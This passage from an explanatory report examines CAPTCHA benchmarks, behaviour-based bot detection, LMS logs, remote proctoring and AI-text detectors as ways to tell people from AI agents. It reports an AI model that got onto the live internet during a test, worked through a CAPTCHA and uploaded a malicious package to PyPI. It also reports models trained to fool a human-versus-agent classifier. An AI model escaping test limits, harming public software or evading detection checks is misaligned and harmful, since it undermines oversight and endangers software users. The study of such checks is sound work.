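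These process checks look promising, but HLL's result tables cover only models and give no human pass rate. A rule that rejects three-quarters of an agent's attempts is useless if most people fail it too. The researchers also wrote the rules themselves, and HLL does not reproduce everything a commercial service monitors. A low pass rate also does not keep an agent out if the website allows more tries. If attempts were independent, an agent that passes 23.8% of the time would have about a two-thirds chance of passing at least once in four tries.

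### Why the scores do not form a trend

On *Open CaptchaWorld*, the best agent solved 40% of puzzles in 2025, compared with 93.3% for people. Opus 4.6 reached 90.0% on HLL in 2026, but the two benchmarks differ in their puzzles, in how an agent may act, and in what counts as a correct answer. The two scores are therefore not evidence that agents more than doubled their success in a year.

*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compares the designs of CAPTCHA benchmarks for AI agents. Agents in Open CaptchaWorld acted through a software tool that cannot make some fine movements. On another benchmark, every agent that used this tool scored zero on 6 of 18 puzzle types, which may reflect the tool more than the AI model. Some benchmarks accept a click anywhere in a box around the target, while others require it to land within the target's exact outline. Open CaptchaWorld has also grown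 from 225 puzzles in its original paper to 463 in its current release.

An agent's average score also depends on which puzzles a benchmark includes and how it weights them. HLL counts each of its ten families equally, so a rare puzzle affects the average as much as a common one. *MirrorCAPTCHA* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identified the CAPTCHAs on 2,095 real websites, sorted them into 18 types and weighted each type by how often a simulated visitor would meet it. This weighted rate is closer to what a website owner wants to know, and it can differ greatly from a plain average for the same agent.

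Combining scores from different studies can even falsely suggest that AI is getting worse at CAPTCHAs. UNU cites a 2024 study from ETH Zurich in which an image-recognition model solved Google's reCAPTCHA photo challenges with 100% accuracy. Roundtable's later *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reports pass rates on Google's reCAPTCHA version 2 demonstration page of 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 28% for GPT-5. The ETH Zurich team used a specialised image model, whereas Roundtable tested general-purpose agents that had to operate the page, and GPT-5 often ran out of time. Roundtable's own figures also depend on whether trials or individual puzzles are counted. An agent could try several puzzles in one trial, so Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of trials while solving no more than 47.1% of the individual puzzles of any one type.

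*COGNITION* (2025) found a similar spread within one study. The best commercial models solved about 60% of its main puzzles on the first try, but under 17% in categories from an outside collection. The paper also cites a system that solved 60.7% of stored puzzles and 70.6% of live ones, so puzzles on real websites are not always harder than those in a laboratory.

Comparing people and agents on the same puzzles avoids most of these problems. In *CaptchaArena*, a small open model scored 71.7% and humans scored 94.1%. The human figure comes from only two people, but the gap is wide enough to show that the agent was behind. The result also shows that an agent can pass most puzzles of this kind without a leading commercial model.

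Evidence on newer models is thinner. During a cybersecurity test, Anthropic's Mythos 5, a more powerful model than any in HLL, gained access to the real internet through the testers' mistake and tried to open an account on PyPI, a public index of Python software. The sign-up page had a CAPTCHA from hCaptcha. Syzov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that the model spent hundreds of pages of a 1,022-page transcript on the CAPTCHA. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, quotes an account in which the model tried to pick out the shape that did not match the others, but reconsidered its conclusions for so long that the challenge expired.

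One incident is not enough to estimate a pass rate, but it is a reason not to assume that HLL's 90.0% applies to live websites. The CAPTCHA delayed the model but did not stop it from eventually uploading a malicious package to PyPI.

### The same answers, different behaviour

If agents pass a puzzle as often as people do, a correct answer doesn't help identify who gave it, though the way they solved the puzzle may still help. *Process Matters More than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compares these two kinds of evidence using 30 short tasks, which Roundtable's *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* calls CogCAPTCHA30. The set combines photo-grid CAPTCHAs with tasks from classic psychology experiments, such as remembering a sequence of digits or judging whether a rotated shape is a mirror image. The team analysed 97 people and 150 agent runs,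 split equally between GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

People and agents did not differ significantly in their success on the CAPTCHAs (p = 0.77). This does not prove that their true pass rates are equal, but the researchers could not usefully separate the two groups by their answers. The agents did click in measurably different patterns. The same three models had done far worse on Google's demonstration page, solving at most 1.9% of the individual puzzles in which one photo spreads across many tiles. CogCAPTCHA30 also included puzzles of that type, so the earlier result is another reason to be careful about saying in general that agents have "matched humans" on CAPTCHAs.

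Agents did about as well as people on 13 of the 30 tasks. For these 13, Rmus and colleagues trained one classifier on the results alone and another on process features, such as whether someone repeats a choice after it was rewarded.

| Tasks | AUROC from results alone | AUROC from process features |
|---|---|---|
| 13 tasks where agents matched people | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 17 tasks where they did not | 0.80 | 0.87 |

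An answer-based check loses nearly all its value once agents do the task as well as humans, but a process-based check does not depend on agents being worse. In surveys, too, typing records identified agents better than attention checks did. However, an AUROC of 0.88 is not enough to determine how many agents the classifier would catch at a cutoff that lets almost all of a website's customers through.

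How long the difference in behaviour will last is also uncertain. Rmus and colleagues examined this on three decision-making tasks, none of them a CAPTCHA. Their classifier mistook at most 20% of runs by unmodified commercial models for human ones. When the team trained models to match the features the classifier measured, it mistook 66% of their runs for human on average, and 90.5% for the most successful model. The rate fell to 39% when the classifier used other features of the same task, and to 20% when the models were given a different task.

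The difference therefore remains useful as long as the people who build an agent do not know what the screen measures, as Roundtable acknowledges. This gives the owner of a process check a reason to keep its features secret and change them often, which makes it difficult for outsiders to verify that the check works. Three of the study's four authors work for a company that sells such checks, so they have a commercial interest in concluding that process evidence is the better kind.

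Another approach is to build puzzles that are harder for agents. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* proposes interactive puzzles, most of which require more than a single screenshot and a little reasoning to solve. They are designed to be quick for a typical person. Such puzzles will need to be retested against each new generation of agents.

### What CAPTCHA providers claim

Companies that sell CAPTCHAs say their current products work. hCaptcha (2026) wrote in February that websites that adopt its business product regularly see total attack volume fall by 70% to 90%. It says it uses many kinds of puzzle at once and quickly withdraws or changes any that automated visitors begin to solve more often. GeeTest, another seller, says the answer to whether CAPTCHAs still work is "No" for older systems and a "Conditional Yes" for those that adapt.

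This argument has some merit. Benchmarks use a fixed set of puzzles, whereas a live service can change its puzzles within days, and Mythos 5 got stuck on an hCaptcha. The 70–90% figure is much harder to interpret, because hCaptcha compares attack traffic before and after a customer adopts its product but does not explain how it tells an attack from an ordinary visit. If it counts only the traffic it recognises as automated, an agent that passes for a person makes the attack volume look lower. The company faces the same problem when it withdraws a puzzle that bots have started to solve, since it must first know which solvers were bots.

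Sellers have also tested their own products against rivals'. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, reports a test by Resemble AI in which six bot-detection tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of disguised agents, while Resemble AI's own tool caught at least 98.8%. In Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, five systems that work in the background detected between 33% and 87% of automated sessions, and Roundtable's own came first. Only a third of those sessions involved AI agents, so these figures are not detection rates for agents alone.

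Neither test reports a false positive rate, so the detection rates are almost meaningless as a guide to what to buy, since a tool that flagged every visitor would catch 100% of agents. Roundtable's test also favours hCaptcha in how it counts detections. When hCaptcha flagged a session as suspicious, it showed a puzzle, and the researchers counted the session as detected unless the agent solved it. Many agents declined to try, though Roundtable says that most of those that tried could easily solve the puzzles. Some of hCaptcha's detections therefore depended on agents declining, and another developer could build agents that don't.

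### What a site owner sees

Some websites were already open to simple bots, so they have little to lose if an agent gets past a CAPTCHA. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the security company DataDome sent ten automated test visitors to each of 21,491 websites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through. DataDome sells bot protection, but anyone with permission to test a site can check this kind of result.

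When an agent passes a working CAPTCHA, the website records a solved puzzle or a good score, as it would for a customer. Fortune (2026) explains that bot-detection systems can measure only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known signature. A report that 5% of visits came from bots therefore means that the system flagged 5% of visits, and an owner who reads it as the share of all visits made by bots will overlook every agent the system failed to recognise.

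When agents that do as well as people replace old bots that usually failed, the puzzle's overall solve rate rises. The owner may take this for good news, such as a better puzzle design or the end of an attack, as with the falling rejection rate in the survey example.

The owner may discover the failure later if the agents do something noticeable, such as posting spam or buying all the tickets to a concert. An agent that opens an account and leaves it unused, or submits a plausible form, gives the owner no such sign. Scoring systems can fail unnoticed in the same way, and they leave even less to examine afterwards, because the visitor submits no answer and the owner may not know why a visitor scored 0.9.

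### The cost to people who fail

CAPTCHAs still stop some people whom the site owner wants to admit. UNU cites a study by the Baymard Institute, which researches online shopping, in which people failed text CAPTCHAs 8.66% of the time on the first attempt, and nearly 30% of the time if capital letters mattered. People who cannot see the images may have to use an audio version. In a 2010 study, audio CAPTCHAs took an average of 28.4 seconds to solve, compared with 9.8 seconds for visual ones, and as many as half of users gave up on the audio ones. Those figures may not describe current products, but the problem remains. Tremors make it hard to click small tiles or drag a slider, and time limits make both harder.

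When programs get better at solving CAPTCHAs, designers usually make the puzzles harder, which also turns away more customers. The harder versions in HLL reduced Opus 4.6's pass rate by more than a third, but they would help a website only if they reduced people's pass rate by less. If people's pass rate fell by more, agents would make up a larger share of the visitors the site admits.

Scoring spares most visitors the puzzle, but it raises privacy concerns. According to UNU, reCAPTCHA collects mouse movements, device details and other data about visitors, and the French data protection authority ruled that it used excessive personal data for purposes other than security. Process checks may also misjudge people whose behaviour is unusual. The 97 people in the CogCAPTCHA30 study all came from Prolific, and a classifier trained on such a group may not recognise someone who navigates by keyboard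 or with a screen reader as human.

Owners often fail to notice these losses. In a 2011 case that UNU describes, the share of visitors who completed a sign-up form rose from 48% to 64% after the owner replaced its CAPTCHA with invisible spam checks. Before the change, people who gave up on the puzzle left the same trace as bots that could not solve it, so the CAPTCHA could record a lost customer as a blocked attack.

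## Remote proctoring and online coursework

A university that teaches online needs to know who is doing the work throughout the semester, whereas a CAPTCHA tests a visitor only once. Most online courses run on a learning management system (LMS), such as Canvas, Blackboard or Brightspace, where students read course materials, post in discussions and take quizzes. For exams, a university may add proctoring (supervision), either in person or remotely through software.

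| Form of supervision | What it records or restricts | What it expects a cheat to do |
|---|---|---|
| LMS activity log | Logins, pages opened, time spent, submissions | Skip the materials, or answer implausibly fast |
| Lockdown browser | The pages and programs a student can open during a test | Switch to another tab or program to find answers |
| Webcam software | Face, head and eye movement, sound | Look away, leave the room, talk to a helper |
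| Live proctor | The same video, watched as it happens | The same, plus anything a person would find odd |
| Supervised room | The student, the desk and sometimes the computer | Use notes or a phone, copy a neighbour, send a stand-in |

Most of these signs come from what a student does to get help. An agent that works in the student's own browser finds the answer and enters it, so the student has no reason to look away or bring in a helper. Supervision that controls the computer, as a lockdown browser is meant to do, can still stop the agent.

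### Why an agent's log looks like participation

When a student opens a reading or submits a quiz, the browser sends a request to the learning management system, which records the account, the page and the time in an activity log. An AI browser working in the student's logged-in session sends the same kind of request from the same account, so the log records its activity as the student's.

Blackboard's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) concludes that no LMS company, including Blackboard, can reliably detect an agent with current technology. McMaster University's *AI Browsers and Agentic AI* calls agent activity "currently undetectable" in Brightspace and other platforms. California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) describes agents' work as "mostly indistinguishable from human activity". These are the judgements of people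 who run or sell the platforms, and none of the three documents describes an experiment.

One experiment suggests that better records make detection possible. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared people with seven AI browsing agents as they booked flights, shopped and used a forum on a test website. The agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse differently from the people. A detector based on these differences identified all seven agents, whereas a commercial system from Cloudflare identified one. The experiment did not include quizzes or coursework, and to use the method, an LMS company would have to collect these records from every student. Developers might also train agents to type and move the mouse more like people. Rmus and colleagues trained models to behave more like people on decision-making tasks.

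Some researchers look for warning signs in the logs that universities already have. *Early Prediction of AI-Assisted Cheating Risk in Online Exams Through Learning Analytics* (2026) examines whether students' LMS behaviour in the first eight weeks predicts their risk of cheating with AI in the final exam. Its measure of risk is also based on behaviour, so a successful prediction would show a correlation between two sets of behaviour but would not confirm that anyone cheated. The study concerns students who get help from AI. If an agent did the coursework, the early logs would record the agent's behaviour, and a model that links regular activity to low risk could rate the student as low-risk.

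This failure can go unnoticed because agents can submit work on time and score well on practice quizzes. McMaster warns of a mismatch between students' results on such low-stakes activities and their readiness for later exams. Those exams may be the first sign of the problem.

Most of the evidence of harm so far comes from sources other than the logs. *MIT report says AI can complete almost any undergraduate assignment it sets* (Constantin, 2026) describes a committee's finding that attendance at office hours and participation in online discussions have fallen at MIT in under three years. Discussion probably fell because students ask a chatbot instead of each other, since agents posting on students' behalf would have kept participation up.

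### What the platform makers propose

Blackboard wants agent makers to identify their agents. It supports a proposed standard, HTTP Message Signatures, under which every request from an agent would carry a cryptographic signature that an LMS could recognise. Universities could then see where students use agents and set rules for that use. The proposal depends on agent makers taking part, because an agent that did not sign its requests would still look like a student.

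Instructure, which owns Canvas, puts more emphasis on exams and course design. In *[Account Settings] Block AI Agents from Logging in to Canvas*, a user asks the company to block every agent that a university has not approved. Renee Carney of Instructure's community team replies that universities can already restrict some automated access from outside a normal login. For agents inside a student's session, Carney recommends using partner companies' proctoring and lockdown browsers for important exams, and designing assignments on which AI is less useful.

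Mills, who teaches writing online, reports in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces* that Instructure had marked an earlier request to block agents "Will not consider". She doubts that better assignments will help much, because a student who delegates a course to an agent may never know what the assignments were. She would like AI companies to instruct their agents not to complete work in student accounts, but says she doesn't know which technical measures are feasible.

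In an earlier Blackboard statement, Anthology said that an institution can prevent access to agents only if it controls the whole network or the student's device, which is realistic for some schools but rarely for universities. It suggested lockdown browsers as another option.

### What universities have documented

Joseph Brown, who directs the academic integrity programme at Colorado State University, recorded an AI browser scoring 5 out of 5 on a sample Canvas quiz. Brown's guidance distinguishes browsers that select the answers themselves, such as Perplexity's, from those that may only display an answer key for the student to copy, such as OpenAI's Atlas. Only the first kind acts as an agent, because a student using the second still enters the answers. Mills also found that Perplexity's browser began completing quizzes in a test account. These tests show that AI browsers can take quizzes,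 but there are too few of them to estimate a pass rate.

Brown recommends Respondus LockDown Browser as the most effective technical solution but does not report testing it against agents. The University of Missouri System's *AI testing threats and countermeasures* rates six exam settings against five kinds of tool. A rating of "defeats" means the setting should completely prevent access to the tool, "makes difficult" means it should significantly reduce use, and "vulnerable" means detection is unlikely in many cases.

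| Exam setting | AI plugins | Browser-based tools | Agentic AI | Covert use of AI | Smart glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, in a room | Defeats | Defeats | Defeats | Makes difficult | Makes difficult |
| Canvas, in a room | Vulnerable | Makes difficult | Makes difficult | Makes difficult | Makes difficult |
| LockDown Browser, in a room | Defeats | Defeats | Defeats | Makes difficult | Makes difficult |
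| Canvas, online | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| LockDown Browser, online | Defeats | Defeats | Defeats | Vulnerable | Vulnerable |
| Honorlock with BrowserGuard, online | Defeats | Defeats | Defeats | Makes difficult | Makes difficult |

Honorlock is a remote proctoring service with a feature called BrowserGuard. In Missouri's ratings, both Honorlock with BrowserGuard and an online lockdown browser "defeat" agents. Honorlock with BrowserGuard rates higher only against smart glasses and covert use of AI, such as on a phone. The ratings therefore imply that controlling the computer stops agents, while watching the student guards against other devices. Supervision in a room rates lower against agents if students use ordinary Canvas there.

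Missouri's ratings describe what each setting "should" do, and it reports no test results. Its confidence in lockdown browsers may be justified, but the University of Twente tested Respondus LockDown Browser and another product in 2016 and 2017 and concluded that neither preserved the validity of digital exams. Those versions are about a decade old, so the result may no longer hold.

Even a lockdown browser that works perfectly protects only the tests that require it. Students do weeks of reading, discussion and homework without one. For that work, the University of Missouri System relies on a rule in its *AI Agents* guidance, which tells people not to open Canvas with an unapproved agent. The university would struggle to notice a breach, for the reasons Blackboard and McMaster give.

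### The Einstein agent

In February 2026 the entrepreneur Advait Paliwal launched Einstein, an agent he marketed as a replacement for the student. An Inside Higher Ed article, excerpted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026), quotes the product's website as promising that Einstein would log into Canvas every day, watch lectures, write papers, join discussions and submit homework, and that it would keep working while the student slept.

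Times Higher Education's *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns* (2026) reports that Paliwal's company, Companion, first responded to a backlash by replacing offers to do assignments in its marketing with offers to prepare flashcards and study plans. The company then took Einstein offline on 26 February, within days of the launch.

Accounts differ on why the site closed. A note added to the Inside Higher Ed article attributes a cease-and-desist letter to Instructure. Paliwal told Times Higher Education that the letter came from CMG Worldwide, which manages the rights to Albert Einstein's name, and CMG confirmed in a statement that it objected to the use of the name. Both companies may have sent letters, but CMG's statement makes the trademark dispute the better-supported explanation. Watkins, in *Einstein & The Rise of Nuisance Tech*, likewise denies that the site closed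 because Canvas tried to block it.

It is also unclear how much of the promised work Einstein could do. In the Tulane Hullabaloo's *AI bot that submits homework for students starts an arms race*, Nicholas Mattei, a computer scientist at Tulane University, asks whether the product was even real and answers, "Maybe not." The case is therefore weak evidence about what agents can do, but it does show how an agent can attract attention through its name and advertising without anyone detecting its work. A university has neither clue when a student quietly uses a general-purpose AI browser.

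Students were paying other people to do their coursework, a practice known as contract cheating, long before AI agents existed. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) cites a study in which requests to the homework-help site Chegg in five science and technology subjects were 196% higher in the middle months of 2020 than in the same months of 2019. An agent costs much less than a human helper.

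### How often proctoring catches cheats

To measure a detection rate, researchers need to know who cheated, which they can't learn from an ordinary exam. Some therefore ask participants to cheat. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues, 2021) reports such an experiment. Thirty computer science students at the University of Twente took a mock exam under Proctorio, which uses the camera, the microphone and keystroke monitoring to give each student a suspicion score. The team asked six students to cheat and five others to act nervously but work honestly.

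| | Cheats caught (of 6) | Honest students suspected (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Proctorio's automatic analysis | 0 | 0 |
| Staff reviewing the recordings | 1 | 1 |

Bergmans and colleagues put the software's detection rate "very close to zero". But only six cheats took part, so the true rate could be as high as about 39% at 95% confidence. The cheats were also unusually capable, could discuss their plans with one another, and had nothing to lose if caught. Ordinary students might be easier to catch, although an earlier informal test at Twente found that the software missed most low-tech cheating too.

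The suspicion scores were little help in deciding whom to investigate. Eindhoven University of Technology recommends that staff always review the 20% of students with the highest scores. With Proctorio's default settings, that group included one of the six cheaters, about as many as random selection would. The researchers then looked for settings that would expose each cheater and found none for three of the six, even though they knew who had cheated.

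Human review was not independent of the software. The reviewers found whole recordings too boring to concentrate on for long, and all of them switched to clicking through the moments that the software had highlighted. They gave the recordings with the lowest suspicion scores only spot checks, so a cheater the software missed was also less likely to get a careful look from a person.

Futurism's *Placebo Effect* reports that Proctorio responded to the findings by offering the news outlet Vice several studies supporting its software. None of them tested whether it catches cheats. Other companies' figures have a similar gap. Honorlock's *13 ways to prevent cheating on online tests* states that 71% of its proctored exam violations involve phones or other secondary devices. That figure covers only the violations the system caught, just as a website's count of bot visits covers only the bots it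 detected.

Teachers who have used proctoring are divided on whether it reduces cheating. In *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023), 11 of 26 users agreed that it does and 11 disagreed. One who agreed estimated that the software catches less than a quarter of cheating and thought its value lay in deterrence. Bergmans and colleagues similarly compare proctoring to a placebo, which works because people believe in it. In *Examining the Examiners* (2021), a survey of about 100 students, 63% said that proctoring made them less likely to cheat. This deterrence could weaken quickly if students learn that the software does not detect AI agents.

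These proctoring studies all predate widely available AI agents. No proctoring product appears to have a published detection rate for agents, so claims that particular products stop them remain publicly untested. *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (2025) notes that most detection research focuses on students' physical behaviour, and that nobody knows how many students use the AI tools made for online exams.

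A method for filling this gap already exists. *A Visual Analytics Approach to Facilitate the Proctoring of Online Exams* (2021) had 24 people take a mock exam, cheat on one of its two question sets, and then report where and how they had cheated. Repeating this design with an agent completing some of the exams would give a detection rate for agents.

### What exam scores can show

Topaz and Bahl describe a study of 648 students in two online courses, in which average scores under webcam proctoring were 13.5 and 18.6 percentage points lower than in earlier, unproctored classes. The researchers attributed the difference to the camera deterring cheating, but acknowledged that the stress of being recorded may have contributed. An analysis combining 49 studies and more than 100,000 test takers found a smaller difference, with unproctored scores 0.20 standard deviations higher. The difference was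 concentrated in questions whose answers are easy to look up.

Score comparisons measure the effect of supervision on a whole group, so they give no detection rate. They can still expose a problem that no log or camera recorded, as they did at Brown University in spring 2026. The economist Roberto Serrano gave 86 students a closed-book, take-home midterm. They averaged 96 out of 100, while his earlier midterms, which he describes as easier, had averaged between 65 and 80. Many papers also used the same convoluted argument, which ChatGPT produced when Serrano gave it his questions.

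Serrano then held the final exam in a supervised room. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine more skipped the final. Among the 59 who completed both exams, the average fell from 95.7 on the midterm to 48.8 on the final. The correlation between their two scores was only 0.06, so a student's midterm score was almost no help in predicting their final score. Two bodies of evidence from before students had modern AI assistants found correlations of 0.58 and 0.59 between the same people's supervised and unsupervised scores.

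Topaz and Bahl show that if both exams measured the same ability, factors such as anxiety or a harder final cannot easily produce this pattern. Widespread use of AI on the midterm would explain it, but so would a final that tested substantially different knowledge. The scores also don't show which students used AI, if any did, or whether they used an agent or typed questions into a chatbot themselves.

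Serrano became suspicious because the midterm results were implausibly good. If the same number of students had submitted AI answers that earned around 80, he would have had much less reason to hold a supervised final and compare the results. Other universities are cutting back on take-home exams without waiting for suspicious results. Topaz and Bahl report that Princeton scheduled 49 take-home finals in spring 2026, down from 168 a year earlier.

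### Objections to heavier monitoring

If cheating is uncommon, most flagged students may be honest, as with the detector for survey answers. Suppose 30 students in a class of 300 cheat, and staff perform as they did at Twente. They would catch 5 of the 30 and wrongly suspect about 11 of the other 270, so more than two-thirds of the suspects would be honest. Each Twente rate is based on a single suspected student, so the real proportion could be much lower or higher. Proctorio itself flagged no honest students, but the test included only 24, so the result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 12%.

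Proctoring also affects students who are never accused of cheating. Woldeab and Brothen (2021), in *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring*, surveyed 237 students who took exams through Proctorio and found anxiety and fear of being wrongly flagged. In *Examining the Examiners*, two participants reported that the software had accused them of cheating, and 12% said monitoring distracted them or caused stress that harmed their performance. The Twente students worried about who would see their recordings, how long the university would keep them, and having to film their rooms.

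Some signals that proctoring software uses are likely to count against disabled students. Proctorio can treat head and eye movement or leaving the room as suspicious, and it identifies abnormalities by comparing a student with the group. A student who has a tic or needs frequent breaks may differ from the group for reasons unrelated to cheating. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) examines how students experience this kind of monitoring and how designers might respond.

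Constantin reports that the EU's AI Act classifies systems that monitor students during tests as high-risk and has banned emotion recognition in education since February 2025.

Supervised rooms avoid some of these problems, but students have to attend in person. California Virtual Campus warns that returning to in-person proctoring would most burden working adults, students with disabilities and others who depend on online courses. Mills cites a study that found 57% of the courses California's community colleges offered in 2023 were fully online. Many students in these courses can't visit campus regularly because of jobs or family duties, so requiring them to take exams there would exclude some of them.

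## Plagiarism checks and AI-text detectors

A university that cannot watch students write can check the work they hand in. The older method is text matching, which Turnitin and similar products use to look for copying. The software splits a submission into short passages and searches for each one in a database of web pages, publications and earlier student work. It then reports the percentage of the text that matches, called the similarity score. If 300 words of a 1,500-word essay match stored documents, the score is 20%.

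A high similarity score does not prove plagiarism, because properly cited quotations match too. But each match points to a document that anyone can open, so staff and the student can both see the evidence for an accusation. Goldbach (2026), who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, recalls in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that this evidence held up in misconduct hearings.

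A low score is much weaker evidence. It shows that the software found little copied text, which suggests honest work only if people who don't write their own work usually copy it. Contract cheating was always an exception, but an AI model can now write a new essay in seconds, with no source for the software to find. That essay can score as low as an honest student's, or lower if the honest student quotes more.

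This failure is silent because text matching still catches copying. If students who used to copy switch to AI, similarity scores fall, and a university that tracks the scores may conclude that plagiarism is declining. Reilly (2026), in *Turnitin proposal to train AI on student work draws criticism*, reports that instructors at Queen's University in Canada still use Turnitin to check similarity scores.

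### The Reading blind test

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes the field experiment at the University of Reading in which examiners missed 94% of AI-written answers. The researchers set up accounts for 33 fictional students in summer 2023 and used them to submit 63 answers by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to take-home exams in five psychology modules. These answers made up about 5% of all submissions. The markers did not know about the study, and the researchers did not edit GPT-4's wording.

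Markers flagged four of the 63 AI answers for any kind of suspected misconduct, and mentioned AI in two of those cases. In the same module, 16% of student submissions scored above the median AI answer. The AI did worse than students in the one final-year module, but the team submitted only three answers there.

The essay exams came with a similarity score and the short-answer exams did not. Markers flagged 4 of the 46 short-answer submissions and none of the 17 essays. That difference could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that the scores made markers less suspicious, but nothing suggests that the scores helped.

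The university's exam software had no AI-text detector at the time, so the 94% is a miss rate for human markers in 2023. Staff may be more alert now, though models have also improved. Goldbach cites research published in November 2026 by England's higher education regulator and Advance HE, based on the views of 244 staff and 91 students. It found that students can use AI to complete many assessments to a high standard with little engagement of their own. The research gathered opinions, so it does not provide a newer miss rate.

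### How AI-text detectors work

An AI-text detector does not look for a source. It estimates whether the wording is statistically typical of an AI model. Such a model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and usually choosing a likely one. A detector can run the same calculation on a finished text. A common measure is perplexity:

**perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ)**

Here n is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to word i given the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Low perplexity means the text is predictable, which some detectors treat as a sign that AI wrote it.

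Other detectors are classifiers, trained on many examples of human and AI text to tell them apart. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the commercial products Pangram and Originality.ai as classifiers, while a third, GPTZero, relies on perplexity and how much it varies within a text.

Both kinds of detector produce a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which a text counts as AI-written. A student accused because of that score has much less evidence to respond to than one accused of plagiarism. Goldbach objects that a detector can produce a score without showing what the score is based on.

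### What commercial detectors catch

Early detectors were poor. Scarfe and colleagues recount that OpenAI withdrew its own, which had recognised only 26% of AI-written text. The best commercial products have since become far more accurate. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested them on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on matching passages from each of four AI models. The table gives the range of results across genres and, for detection rates, across models.

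| Detector | Measure | Long (novels, CVs) | Medium (news, blogs) | Short (reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | False positive rate | 0% | 0–0.1% | 0.5–0.8% |
| Pangram | Detection rate | 100% | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| Originality.ai | False positive rate | 0.1–0.3% | 0–0.3% | 1.7–2.2% |
| Originality.ai | Detection rate | 99.4–100% | 97.9–100% | 95.5–100% |
| GPTZero | False positive rate | 0–0.5% | 0.5–1.0% | 1.0–2.4% |
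| GPTZero | Detection rate | 96.8–100% | 95.5–100% | 93.0–99.5% |

The short passages averaged roughly 80 to 130 words. On passages under 50 words, false positive rates reached 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero in the worst genre, and GPTZero missed considerably more AI text. Detectors had similar trouble with survey answers of a few words. An older open-source detector in the same test wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of human passages, so readers can infer little about any one product from a finding about "AI detectors" in general.

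These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because Jabarian and Imas picked the best cutoff for each genre using the same passages they tested the detectors on. A university cannot do this because it doesn't know who wrote its students' essays. With a single cutoff of 0.5, Pangram and GPTZero still missed less than 3% of each model's text, but Originality.ai missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4.

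Jabarian and Imas recommend that an institution first decide how many false positives it can accept, then adjust each detector's cutoff to stay within that limit. Pangram was the only detector that could meet a limit of 0.5% without missing much more AI text.

Epoch AI got similar results with newer models and the detector versions available in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%, mostly fiction. All three caught at least 99% of the text that AI wrote from a simple request. In a harder condition, they missed 10% to 18% of the AI text, and roughly a quarter or more of the scientific writing.

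### When a new model appears

Developers train AI-text detectors on writing from the models available at the time. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) examined how the arrival of new models affects detection. They used 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, to rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They then trained their own detectors, setting each to flag 1% of human-written abstracts.

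A detector trained only on a company's earlier models caught more than 85% of rewrites by the company's next model in 18 of 20 cases. In the other two cases, it caught only 26.6% of rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, after catching more than 99% for Meta's previous model. These two models also differed most in vocabulary from their predecessors, so a sudden change in word choice may be a sign that a detector needs retesting.

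Nakajima and Mizuno then tested Pangram, which flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts. Its miss rate ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Epoch AI had tested the same version, 3.3.2, and it caught every passage written from a simple request. Both results can be right, because the studies used different models and Nakajima and Mizuno's texts began as human abstracts. A journal could not have predicted the Muse-Glimmer result from a good benchmark score or a low false positive rate.

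Suppose a journal receives 1,000 abstracts, 200 of them rewritten by AI. At its measured rates, Pangram would flag about 187 abstracts if the authors had used GPT-5 and about 40 if they had used Muse-Glimmer. An editor who saw flags fall by more than three-quarters, with almost no complaints from wrongly accused authors, could easily believe that a warning to authors had worked.

Adding more detectors does not avoid the trade-off between catching AI text and wrongly flagging human text. Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 detectors, one for each model version, and flagged any abstract that triggered at least one. This caught nearly all the AI text but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

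### AI-edited text

Most of these tests compare human text with text that a model wrote or rewrote in full. But a person may ask a model only to polish a draft, and published estimates of how often detectors flag polished drafts differ enormously.

*Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) had a model make what the paper calls extremely minor edits to human text. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a model improve the prose of published abstracts. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, used models to polish the grammar, flow and clarity of old peer reviews (researchers' reports on each other's papers).

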